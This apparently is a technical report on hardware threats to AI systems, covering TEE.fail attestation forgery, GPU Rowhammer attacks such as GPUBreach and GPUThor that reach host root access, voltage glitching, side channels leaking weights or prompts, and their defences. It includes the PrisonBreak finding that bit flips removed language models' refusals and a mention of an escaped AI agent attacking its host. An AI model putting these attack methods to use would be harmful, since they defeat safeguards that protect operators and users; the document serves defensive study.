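Submitting work to the GPU also takes longer. The main processor tells the GPU to run one operation at a time, and each of these submissions took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on, compared with 3.45 without it. Asad and Grunseid round the difference to 12 microseconds. They then built an artificial workload that imitates one decoding step, in which a model produces the next token for each of eight requests. It needs about 181 submissions, so the predicted extra time is

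181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured step went from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, an increase of 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per submission. The paper doesn't explain the per-submission figure. It calls 12 microseconds "a floor" and reports about 31 microseconds per submission when the protected group contained eight GPUs.

Part of the gap may come from lost overlap between the processor and the GPU. Without protection, the processor can prepare the next submission while the GPU is busy, which hides most of the submission time. If the GPU sat idle during every submission with protection on, its 2.5 milliseconds of work plus 181 submissions at 15.7 microseconds each would take 5.3 milliseconds. That would explain only 2.7 of the 3.7 extra milliseconds.

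Asad and Grunseid also present a test on real serving software as confirmation of the 12-microsecond model, but they calculated the number of submissions in that test by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds, so the agreement is circular.

The remedy, which is better established than the model, is for a developer to record a whole decoding step as a "graph" and submit it all at once. In the artificial workload, this cut the time the protection added from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09. Real serving software often splits the step into many smaller graphs, so it gets only part of the benefit.

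Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encryption reduces NVLink's bandwidth by 11–18%. With a 10–13% slowdown, a 40-day run would take four or five days longer. But these tests used eight GPUs in one server, whereas the Olmo team trained on up to 1,024. Confidential computing blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card, so data going to another server has to pass through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training, so their figures can't predict the slowdown for a large run.

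### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the encryption of its main memory. The researchers used an interposer, a device connected between the processor and a memory module to record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces.

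The interposer captures only encrypted data. But the encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read a value but can tell when it repeats. If a program keeps writing "approve" or "refuse" to one address, the observer sees two patterns and needs to learn only once which word each one represents.

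That was enough to extract a signing key. To make an ECDSA signature, a program picks a secret random number k and processes it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from a small table. The researchers recorded how each table entry looked when encrypted, then matched later traffic to those entries and worked out k. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d from the signature, which consists of two numbers r and s, and the hash h of the signed message:

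d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

where n is a public constant and "mod n" means that the arithmetic wraps around at n. A single signature was enough.

In this way, Chuang and colleagues obtained the key used to certify attestation reports on a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign a report that identified any computer as a genuine confidential virtual machine. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those chips can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but someone recording the memory traffic can still see it.

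The attack undermined NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU. A customer trusts a GPU partly because a confidential virtual machine controls it. The researchers used a forged Intel report to pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one, and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as if it came from theirs. The customer's checks passed even though the AI workload ran with no TEE protection.

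The researchers also had to modify the server's operating system to steer the right data to the memory module they were watching. Both steps would be hard for an outsider in a guarded data centre but easy for a dishonest operator. An attacker could also buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge reports for other machines. Guards at the customer's chosen data centre don't prevent this if the customer accepts a report from any genuine chip.

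Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, became public shortly before TEE.fail. They worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TEE.fail as a flaw to fix. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel confirmed the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but maintained that such physical attacks are out of scope. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigations.

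They reason that server TEEs are for data centres, where the operator provides the physical security. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption to protect as much as a terabyte, and it told the researchers that no update can change the encryption in existing chips.

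The exclusion is consistent, but it conflicts with a common reason for buying the technology, which is to avoid trusting the operator. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company still gets useful protection against hackers and most employees. Someone who sends secrets to a stranger's computer because it passed attestation gets very little protection. The chips also don't meet RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5, which include a TEE that resists physical attack.

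For now, a list of registered chips can limit keys to machines in secure buildings, and it also helps against relayed reports. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun to add such lists or location checks.

### Memory protection for smaller accelerators

The accelerator in a car or robot often uses separate memory chips that an attacker with the right tools could reach. Its memory protection therefore has to withstand someone who can read, change and replay the traffic between the accelerator and those chips. Designers combine three mechanisms to do this.

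Encryption comes first, in a form that avoids the weakness behind TEE.fail. In counter mode, the chip calculates a block of random-looking bits, called a pad, from a secret key K, the data's address and a version number that increases with every write. It then combines the pad with the plaintext P to get the encrypted data C:

C = P ⊕ AES_K(address ‖ version)

Here AES is the standard encryption algorithm, ‖ joins two values, and ⊕ (XOR) flips each bit of P wherever the pad has a 1. Because the version number changes, writing the same data twice gives two different results. The chip can calculate the pad while it waits for the data, which hides much of the delay.

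Counter mode doesn't reveal tampering, so the chip also stores an integrity tag for each block. The tag is a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, so an attacker who changes the data can't calculate the new tag. An 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block increases memory traffic by 12.5%.

An attacker could still restore an old block together with its old tag, for example to bring back last month's weights. To detect this replay, the chip needs a trustworthy record of each block's current version number. Intel's SGX kept these numbers in ordinary memory and protected them with a tree of tags, in which each tag covered several below it and the top one stayed on the chip. Checking one block can require reading several levels of the tree.

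AI accelerators can avoid most of that work because their sequence of operations is largely fixed in advance. A design called MGX has the chip calculate each version number from its position in the sequence, so it doesn't have to store the numbers or the tree. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, go further and combine the tags for a whole layer of the network into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. They compared the designs on a data-centre accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and a phone accelerator modelled on a Samsung chip:

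| Design | Slowdown, data-centre chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| One tag per layer | Close to zero | Close to zero |

All these figures come from simulations, mostly of small, older networks, so a car maker would need to repeat the comparison on real chips with its own driving model.

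The encryption in Xuan and colleagues' design also has a worrying shortcut. To save chip area, it calculates one pad per block and varies it for each 16-byte piece by mixing in combinations of AES's internal keys. Zeros are common in neural networks, and if two pieces of a block are both zero, XORing their encrypted forms cancels the shared pad and leaves only a combination of internal keys. An attacker might be able to work back from several of these to the main key. This attack compares pads, so it could work even if each pad looks random, as Xuan and colleagues argue. A manufacturer could keep the single tag per layer and use ordinary counter mode, but would need more encryption circuits.

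Covering more data with each tag also delays the check. With a tag for every 64 bytes, the chip can verify each block before using it. With one tag per layer, it has to read the whole layer first, and with one tag for the entire model, the check finishes only when inference ends. By then, an altered weight may already have produced a steering command, so the car has to hold each command until the check passes.

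## Detecting and preventing corrupted memory and computation

Memory can change without anyone writing to it, and a processor can get a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Integrity tags would catch the first problem, but they are still rare on GPUs. They would not catch the second, because the chip calculates the tag from its own result, even when that result is wrong. Many of these errors come from faulty or ageing parts, but attackers can also cause them, sometimes just by running an ordinary program.

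### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the half-precision format, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction F. The value is

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1,024)

For 0.5, E is 14 (01110 in binary) and F is 0. If the first bit of the exponent flips, E becomes 30 (11110) and 0.5 becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005.

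Most weights are smaller than 1, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536. A network adds up many products of weights and inputs, so one product that is tens of thousands of times too large dominates the sum. Large language models usually use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. The same flip in that format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

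An error of that size is easy to notice because the model outputs nonsense. Carefully chosen bit flips can be harder to notice. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues got language models to answer harmful requests by flipping at most 25 bits.

### Rowhammer and refresh

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading any cell activates its whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the rows beside it. Charge also leaks away over time, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second by reading and rewriting it. Rowhammer means activating a row so often between refreshes that bits in a neighbouring row flip. The attacker's program only reads its own data, so ordinary memory protection doesn't block it.

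Researchers described Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory in 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory, which is common on graphics cards. A bit flipped after as few as 12,300 activations of one row. The card refreshes each row about every 22 milliseconds, and in that time one bank (a section of a memory chip that can open one row at a time) can perform about 500,000 activations. To stop any row from reaching 12,300 activations between refreshes, the card would have to refresh its memory about 40 times as often, which would leave little or no time for other work.

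Memory makers instead use target row refresh, in which the chip tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows. On the A6000, hammering 16 or fewer rows in a bank caused no bit flips, while hammering 17 or more consistently caused them. Lin and colleagues concluded that the chip tracks 16 rows per bank, so an attacker can fill the tracker with decoy rows.

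Two newer designs should work better, though both require memory chips that support them. Refresh management gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is busy. Per-row activation counting counts activations for every row, so decoys can't crowd out the row being hammered.

### What error-correcting codes can repair

Error-correcting codes (ECC) can repair some flips that get past the refresh defences. They store extra bits that let the memory system work out what the data used to be. The simplest code that shows how this works, and where it stops working, stores every bit four times and takes a majority vote. Suppose the original bit was 0:

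| Flipped copies | Memory holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0000 | Reads 0 |
| One | 0100 | Reads 0 and repairs the odd copy |
| Two | 0110 | A tie: reports an error it can't repair |
| Three | 0111 | Reads 1 and "repairs" the last correct copy |

If three bits flip, the attempted repair leaves the data wrong, but the log records a successful correction. Engineers call codes of this kind SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. Practical ones need far fewer extra bits than this one, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data.

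NVIDIA hasn't published the error-correcting code it uses for GDDR6. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred its layout by hammering a card with ECC on and watching which errors it corrected. They think each 16 bytes of data has its own one-byte SECDED code. But eight check bits can guarantee SECDED protection for at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes is 128, so either the layout is different or the code misses some double-bit flips.

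### GPUHammer

With ECC off, the GPUHammer attack produced eight bit flips across four banks of the A6000. The researchers used some of these flips against five image-recognition models with half-precision weights. They assumed that the attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, as some cloud services allow, and that the victim's software reused memory as soon as the attacker released it. Under these conditions, the attacker could place the victim's weights on a cell known to flip.

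The team tried four of the eight flips. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, placing a different weight on the weak cell each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips changed the first exponent bit. Either one alone could reduce a model's accuracy to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Without the flips, the models' accuracy ranged from 57% to 80%. The other two flips changed fraction bits and made almost no difference.

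Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes an attack look stronger than a typical attempt. This matters little here, because with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC. In its notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA cited the researchers' finding that ECC stopped the attack. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta generation to Blackwell. Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into their memory chips use it automatically.

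On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up about 6% of the memory, so some owners leave it off. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the researchers also warned that attacks with more bit flips might overwhelm ECC.

### GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge

Rowhammer can do more than ruin a model's accuracy. In 2026, three teams used it to take over the GPU's host computer.

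*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations and are stored in the GPU's own memory. The researchers arranged for one of their program's page tables to sit on a weak cell, then flipped a bit so that an entry pointed to another page table. Their program could then edit its own translations and read or write anything in the GPU's memory.

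With ECC off on an A6000, they used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed one branch in the GPU code that multiplies matrices, which reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so a check that only hashes the weights would not have detected the attack.

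Finally, they got a root shell, which gives complete control of the host computer. Servers can use an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device may access, to contain a compromised GPU. It didn't stop this attack because the GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's memory, and the driver used the data there without checking it. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver check everything that comes from the GPU. They also suggest keeping page tables away from user data, so a program can't hammer the rows beside them.

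The team notified NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Two cloud providers were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, so it was realistic to assume that ECC was off.

GDDRHammer and GeForge, attacks from two other teams, also gave attackers control of the host's memory, but only when the IOMMU was disabled. The IOMMU is disabled by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

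### GPUThor

The earlier attacks activated each decoy row about as often as each row next to their target. They needed many decoys, so most of their activations did nothing to the target. GPUThor activates the rows next to its target much more often than any single decoy and exploits how rarely the chip performs protective refreshes.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
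| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

With ECC off, the higher rate cut the time needed to take over the host through an A6000 from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method to about one minute with GPUThor's.

With ECC off, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each card and found 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three had. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

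The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned, because the provider of the other three cards didn't let customers turn ECC on. Hammering four banks of the A6000 for about a day each produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it changed to another wrong value without reporting an error. Each of the 94 killed every job on the card and forced a reset. At about one such error an hour, with 0.3 hours needed to restart a cloud server each time, the card would be out of service almost 23% of the time.

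The team also got root access with ECC on. The single triple flip was enough even with the IOMMU on, because the card kept running normally afterward. Double flips worked only with the IOMMU off. The card keeps running for about ten milliseconds after detecting a double flip, which gave the attack time to alter the host's memory. Finding usable flips on that card took about four days, and the attack then took a few minutes at most.

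NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. According to a summary of the notice by OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with an IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and a review of who shares each GPU. The company suggests data-centre products for customers who need more assurance, and says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host.

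That is correct for double flips. The triple flip shows that the IOMMU isn't a complete defence, although the researchers found only one in about four days of hammering that card. A customer who follows NVIDIA's advice is much harder to attack, but an attacker with enough time may still succeed.

### Memory in data-centre GPUs

The A100, H100 and most other GPUs used to train large models have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of chips stacked inside the processor's package. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which also uses HBM. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards with GDDR6, so results for one GDDR6 card model don't carry over to another.

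The negative results are only mildly reassuring. Each of GPUThor's tests on these other cards covered one gigabyte of memory and used methods developed for the four vulnerable ones. Laboratory tests on HBM2 chips outside a GPU have caused flips after around 20,000 activations, so HBM isn't immune in principle. HBM3 has ECC inside the memory chips, which should make attacks harder but also hides single flips from testers. Researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5 memory.

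A100 and newer GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so other customers' jobs keep running. This helps against deliberate crashes but wouldn't help against a triple flip, if someone managed to cause one.

### Accidental errors in large training runs

Hardware also fails without an attacker. A chip may have a manufacturing defect that only certain inputs expose, or it may wear out. If an arithmetic circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, ECC can't catch the error, because it only detects changes made to the result after it is encoded. Engineers call an undetected error of this kind silent data corruption.

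Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused about half of them, and Meta attributed six, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption. That rate is consistent with a 2023 report on Google's Gemini models, whose developers expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

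At Meta's rate per GPU, a run on 1,024 GPUs would average one case about every 144 days, and a run on 100,000 would average one every day and a half. The true rates are probably higher, because Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui and colleagues studied errors that the hardware did report, using data from 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs over two and a half years. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100, though each H100 also had more memory. They estimated that operators of larger systems would need about 5% spare capacity to cover failures.

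One bad GPU can affect a whole training run. Usually, each GPU computes adjustments to the weights from different examples, and the system averages them, so an error from one GPU affects every copy of the weights. A very large error makes the training loss (how badly the model predicts) jump or turns the weights into invalid values. A small one may disappear like other noise in training. Errors between these extremes are the worrying ones, especially if a defective chip keeps producing the same error.

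Google's team looked for such chips by repeating a training step exactly and comparing the results. It also tested idle machines and kept spares ready. Once engineers find a bad chip, they have to decide how far back to roll the training run. If the chip was faulty for three days, every checkpoint from those days is suspect, even though each one still matches its hash.

### Faults injected by someone holding the device

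An attacker with physical access can also cause errors by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply, so that the processor skips an instruction or reads a wrong value. This is called voltage fault injection, or glitching. A pulse from a small coil held above the chip can have a similar effect without changing the wiring. A laser can disturb a few chosen transistors, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package and use expensive laboratory equipment.

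The most valuable target is often a security check rather than the model. If a glitch makes the boot code skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature, the attacker can run any software. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how researchers bypassed the boot security of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. NVIDIA had used fuses to disable a bootloader meant for factory testing. A glitch turned it back on, which let the researchers run their own code with the highest privileges and extract decryption keys.

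A more recent attack changed the fuses themselves. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, glitched a cryptocurrency mining card that has the same chip design as the A100. NVIDIA had limited the card to 8 gigabytes of memory. The glitch let Kate blow fuses at will, which unlocked 80 gigabytes and made the card about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost at $8.

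Chips use fuses to store key hashes and security settings, so a designer who expects attackers to have physical access shouldn't assume that only the factory can blow those fuses.

Chip designers can add sensors that reset the chip when the voltage or clock signal is abnormal. The boot code can repeat important checks after random delays, so that one well-timed glitch isn't enough to bypass them. It can also represent "approved" as a long pattern of bits, which a single flip can't produce. Some processors for cars run two cores in lockstep, meaning that both do the same work and a circuit compares their results. One core often runs a couple of clock cycles behind the other, because a glitch could otherwise cause the same error in both.

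### Checking a matrix product

Running a whole model twice would catch most calculation errors, but it doubles the cost. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, has a much cheaper check. Suppose an accelerator multiplies a matrix of inputs A by a matrix of weights B:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. When the system loads the weights, it adds up each row of B and stores the sums, 11 and 15. After each multiplication, it multiplies A by those two sums:

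1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

These should equal the row sums of the answer, and they do, since 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the check fails.

The check also catches a weight that changes after loading. If the 8 in B becomes 9, the answer's rows add up to 43 and 97, which no longer match the stored sums. A system that recalculated the sums from the damaged weights would miss this error, because both sides of the comparison would use the same wrong weight.

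Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and checking the result takes about 3n². With n = 4,096, the check adds less than 0.04% to the arithmetic. The actual overhead is higher unless the program sums the rows as it produces them, because otherwise the chip has to read the result again.

Computers round most results, so the two sides rarely match exactly. The check has to allow a small difference, and it misses errors smaller than that. An attacker who can choose the errors can also make them cancel out within a row, for instance by adding 8 to one number and subtracting 8 from its neighbour. Multiplying the numbers by secret random values before adding them makes this much harder. The check covers only matrix multiplication, so other operations need other protection.

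### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops or catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer per GPU | Hammering of another customer's data | Malicious code in the customer's own jobs; accidents | Unused capacity |
| ECC with alarms | Single flips; nearly all double flips | Many triple flips; wrong arithmetic | Up to 10% of speed and about 6% of memory on an A6000 |
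| Refresh management or per-row counting | Rowhammer itself | Wrong arithmetic; glitches | New memory chips |
| Weight checksums | Weights that changed after loading | Altered code; flips that come and go between checks | Rereading all the weights |
| Matrix checks | Wrong products; changed weights, if the sums date from loading | Very small errors; other operations | Little arithmetic, some memory traffic |
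| Duplicated computation | Most errors that affect one copy | Errors that both copies share | About double |

Giving each customer a whole GPU is the most effective defense against Rowhammer attacks between customers. Confidential computing already does this, so GPUHammer expected it to prevent such tampering. Whole-GPU allocation doesn't protect the host from a malicious program inside the customer's own job, such as a bad package or an AI agent that has escaped its limits. GPUBreach lists the effect of its attack under confidential computing as unknown.

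Any GPU that holds valuable weights should have ECC on, since a slowdown of up to 10% is small compared with the harm a single bit flip can do. Weight checksums are worth adding for inference, where the weights stay fixed. Checksums should also cover the code on the GPU, because the GPUBreach attack altered a model's results without touching its weights. In a moving car, when these checks run matters as much as what they cover.

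Duplicating an entire training run is hard to justify, but repeating a sample of the steps on another GPU is practical. The rarer a fault is, the longer this method takes to find it. If a defective GPU corrupts one step in 1,000 and the operator repeats a random 1% of all steps, only one step in 100,000 will be both corrupted and repeated, so finding the fault will take 100,000 steps on average. Matrix checks on every step would find a fault in the multiplication much sooner. The repeated steps also have to perform every addition in the same order as the originals, or harmless rounding differences will look like faults.

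Duplicating computation works better in a safety-critical controller than in a training cluster, because the controller does far less computing. The two copies should load their weights separately, because otherwise a single bit flip can make both produce the same wrong answer.

### What each failure leaves in the logs

| Failure | What an operator sees |
|---|---|
| Any flip with ECC off | Nothing from the hardware |
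| Single flip with ECC on | The count of corrected errors rises |
| Double flip with ECC on | An uncorrectable error; on an A6000, every job on the card stops |
| Triple flip with ECC on | Possibly just one more corrected error |
| Wrong arithmetic | Nothing from the hardware; perhaps a jump in training loss or a failed matrix check |
| Changed weights | A checksum that no longer matches |
| Glitch during start-up | Unexplained resets or failed starts, if the device was keeping logs |

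Operators shouldn't ignore corrected errors, because a triple flip can look like a successful repair. Corrected errors can also give early warning of Rowhammer, since an attacker looking for a useful double flip will usually cause many single flips first. On the A6000 with ECC off, GPUThor caused about 57,000 flips in four banks, but only 53 pairs fell within the same 16 bytes.

Lin and colleagues found that the error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so a card under heavy attack could look stable to someone who checks once a week. Operators should record the count every few minutes and set the alarm on how fast it rises.

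Uncorrectable errors leave a more lasting trace. After each one, the card replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank on these cards has eight spares, and the ninth error sets a flag marking the card as eligible for warranty replacement. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours of hammering. An operator who sees the flag should find out which jobs were running before sending the card back, because the same customer could attack a new card in the same server just as easily.

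## Limiting leaks from power, timing and shared hardware

An attacker who shares a GPU with other customers may be able to learn their secrets without corrupting any data. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the numbers it processes, and its response times vary with where the data is stored. These unintended sources of information are called side channels. Encrypting stored data doesn't stop these leaks, and passive measurements don't appear in error logs.

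### Recovering weights from power and radio signals

Chips use power when bits change, so the power drawn while storing a number depends partly on how many 1s it has in binary. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by 3, an input the attacker knows. A weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four 1s, while a weight of 6 gives 18, which is 10010 and has two. One measurement is too noisy to identify the weight, and many weights give the same count, so the attacker repeats the measurement with different inputs and keeps the candidate weight whose predicted counts best fit the measurements.

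*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices. The researchers first recorded the chip's power use during 50,000 runs with known weights. Then 171 recordings (traces) were enough to recover an unknown 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of trials. But this was just one of the network's 67 weights, and the researchers knew the network's architecture, chose its input and used the same board for both stages.

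On larger chips, calculations running in parallel obscure each other's power signals. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the useful part of one multiplication unit's signal shrank almost to nothing once more than 16 units ran together. An attacker then needs a small electromagnetic probe that can pick out one area of the chip.

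In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues held such a probe over a Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, which is sold with its silicon exposed. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. An earlier attack on an older Jetson took about 15 million traces over ten days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). At that pace, collecting 300,000 traces would take about five hours.

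The attack relied on setting most inputs to zero, so that each result depended on only one weight. This doesn't work on language models, which convert text into fixed lists of numbers that the attacker can't choose freely. Horvath and colleagues also picked up signals from a language model running on an RTX 4090 graphics card one metre away, behind glass. They used two million traces and assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights. In three tests, the correct value of an eighth weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. They say exploiting this leak is not yet practical.

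### An architecture is not a model

A model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, is much easier to recover. *Energon* (2025) describes how a program without special privileges can work out the architecture of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from an NVIDIA GPU's power and temperature readings. The weights remain secret, so the attacker still has to train a substitute. If the target uses a published architecture, the attacker learns almost nothing new.

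In *Energon*, inputs designed to fool substitute image models also fooled the originals 93% of the time. An attacker may therefore not need the exact weights of a car's vision system to deceive it.

Someone who wants to sell a copy of the model usually needs nearly all of its weights, and 288 is a tiny fraction of the 32 billion in Olmo 3. However, Horvath and colleagues point out that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA, and that a thief would need only those. Nobody in their study extracted a full set of LoRA weights.

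### Reading a user's text

People often run a model on their own device to keep their conversations private. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tested that protection on a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model with a billion weights. They held a probe under the board and recorded 120,750 traces while the model produced 50 words related to health and privacy. They trained a classifier on most of the traces, and it identified the word in 97.2% of the rest.

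The conditions favoured the attack, because every prompt in the main experiment made the model say "hello" and then the word, the processor ran at a fixed speed, and an electrical signal marked the start of the calculation. The best version of the system ranked the correct token among its top 100 guesses, out of 128,256 possible tokens, in 67% of cases with words it hadn't trained on. That is too imprecise for a transcript but may be enough to reveal that someone is discussing an illness.

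A cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, can leak text to another program on the same machine. When a language model reads a token, it looks up that token's row in a large table, which brings the row into the cache. The attacker's program can time its own memory accesses to learn which rows the model just used. In 2025, Adiletta and Sunar used this method on a processor's cache to recover up to 40% of English text from a single run. *SLAC* (2026) extends the method to Apple chips, where a program on the main processor can observe a model on the GPU through a cache they share. The attackers profiled only the 3,000 most common tokens, which covered over 95% of their test prompts, and used their own copy of the model to choose between likely words.

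Some models send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The choice depends on the text, so the pattern of experts is another clue about the text. On an A6000 GPU, *MoEcho* (2025) used performance counters and a shared cache of address translations to identify the experts a model had selected.

Timing alone usually reveals less. *PAGE404* (2026) measured delays as a GPU moved blocks of memory and used traces from 20 prompts to estimate the length of another customer's prompt and answer. The estimate assumed that customer's model handled one request at a time, but busy services process many together.

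Separate GPUs don't fully prevent timing leaks if they are in the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack in which one customer estimates the length of another's answers from delays in the server's main memory. A very short answer suggests that the model refused the request, but the attacker can't detect refusals this way if the model writes long ones.

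### Leftovers, stored prompts and packet sizes

Memory can also leak a customer's data after a job ends. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear a fast on-chip memory between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there. On one AMD card, each query to a model with seven billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

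Another leak comes from reusing work across requests. Before a language model answers, it must process the whole prompt. Many services store the intermediate results and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. If customers share the store, one customer can infer from a fast response that someone else recently sent the same opening.

Suppose a clinic's software fills in a form of 480 tokens. The first 320 are always the same. The diagnosis comes next, followed by fixed instructions. The server needs 0.5 milliseconds for each new token and 20 milliseconds for everything else. An attacker who knows the form can try different diagnoses:

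| Request | Tokens already stored | New tokens | Time to first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form that nobody has sent | 0 | 480 | 260 ms |
| Right form, wrong diagnosis | 320 | 160 | 100 ms |
| Right form, right diagnosis | 480 | Almost none | About 20 ms |

Ordinary network delays of around 10 milliseconds wouldn't hide an 80-millisecond gap. With 50 possible diagnoses, the attacker needs at most 50 requests. However, each guess gives only one clean measurement, because the server then stores the attacker's own request too. A match doesn't identify the patient unless the form includes a name.

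The simplest remedy is a separate store for each customer. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this removes the timing link between customers but also loses the benefit of sharing. In the example, each customer's first request would take 160 milliseconds longer, because the server would have to process the 320 common tokens again. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) proposes isolating a stored opening only when its pattern of reuse looks suspicious. *Mirage* points out that such designs still slow down innocent users of a flagged opening. A provider can reasonably share its own published instructions between customers and keep everything after them separate.

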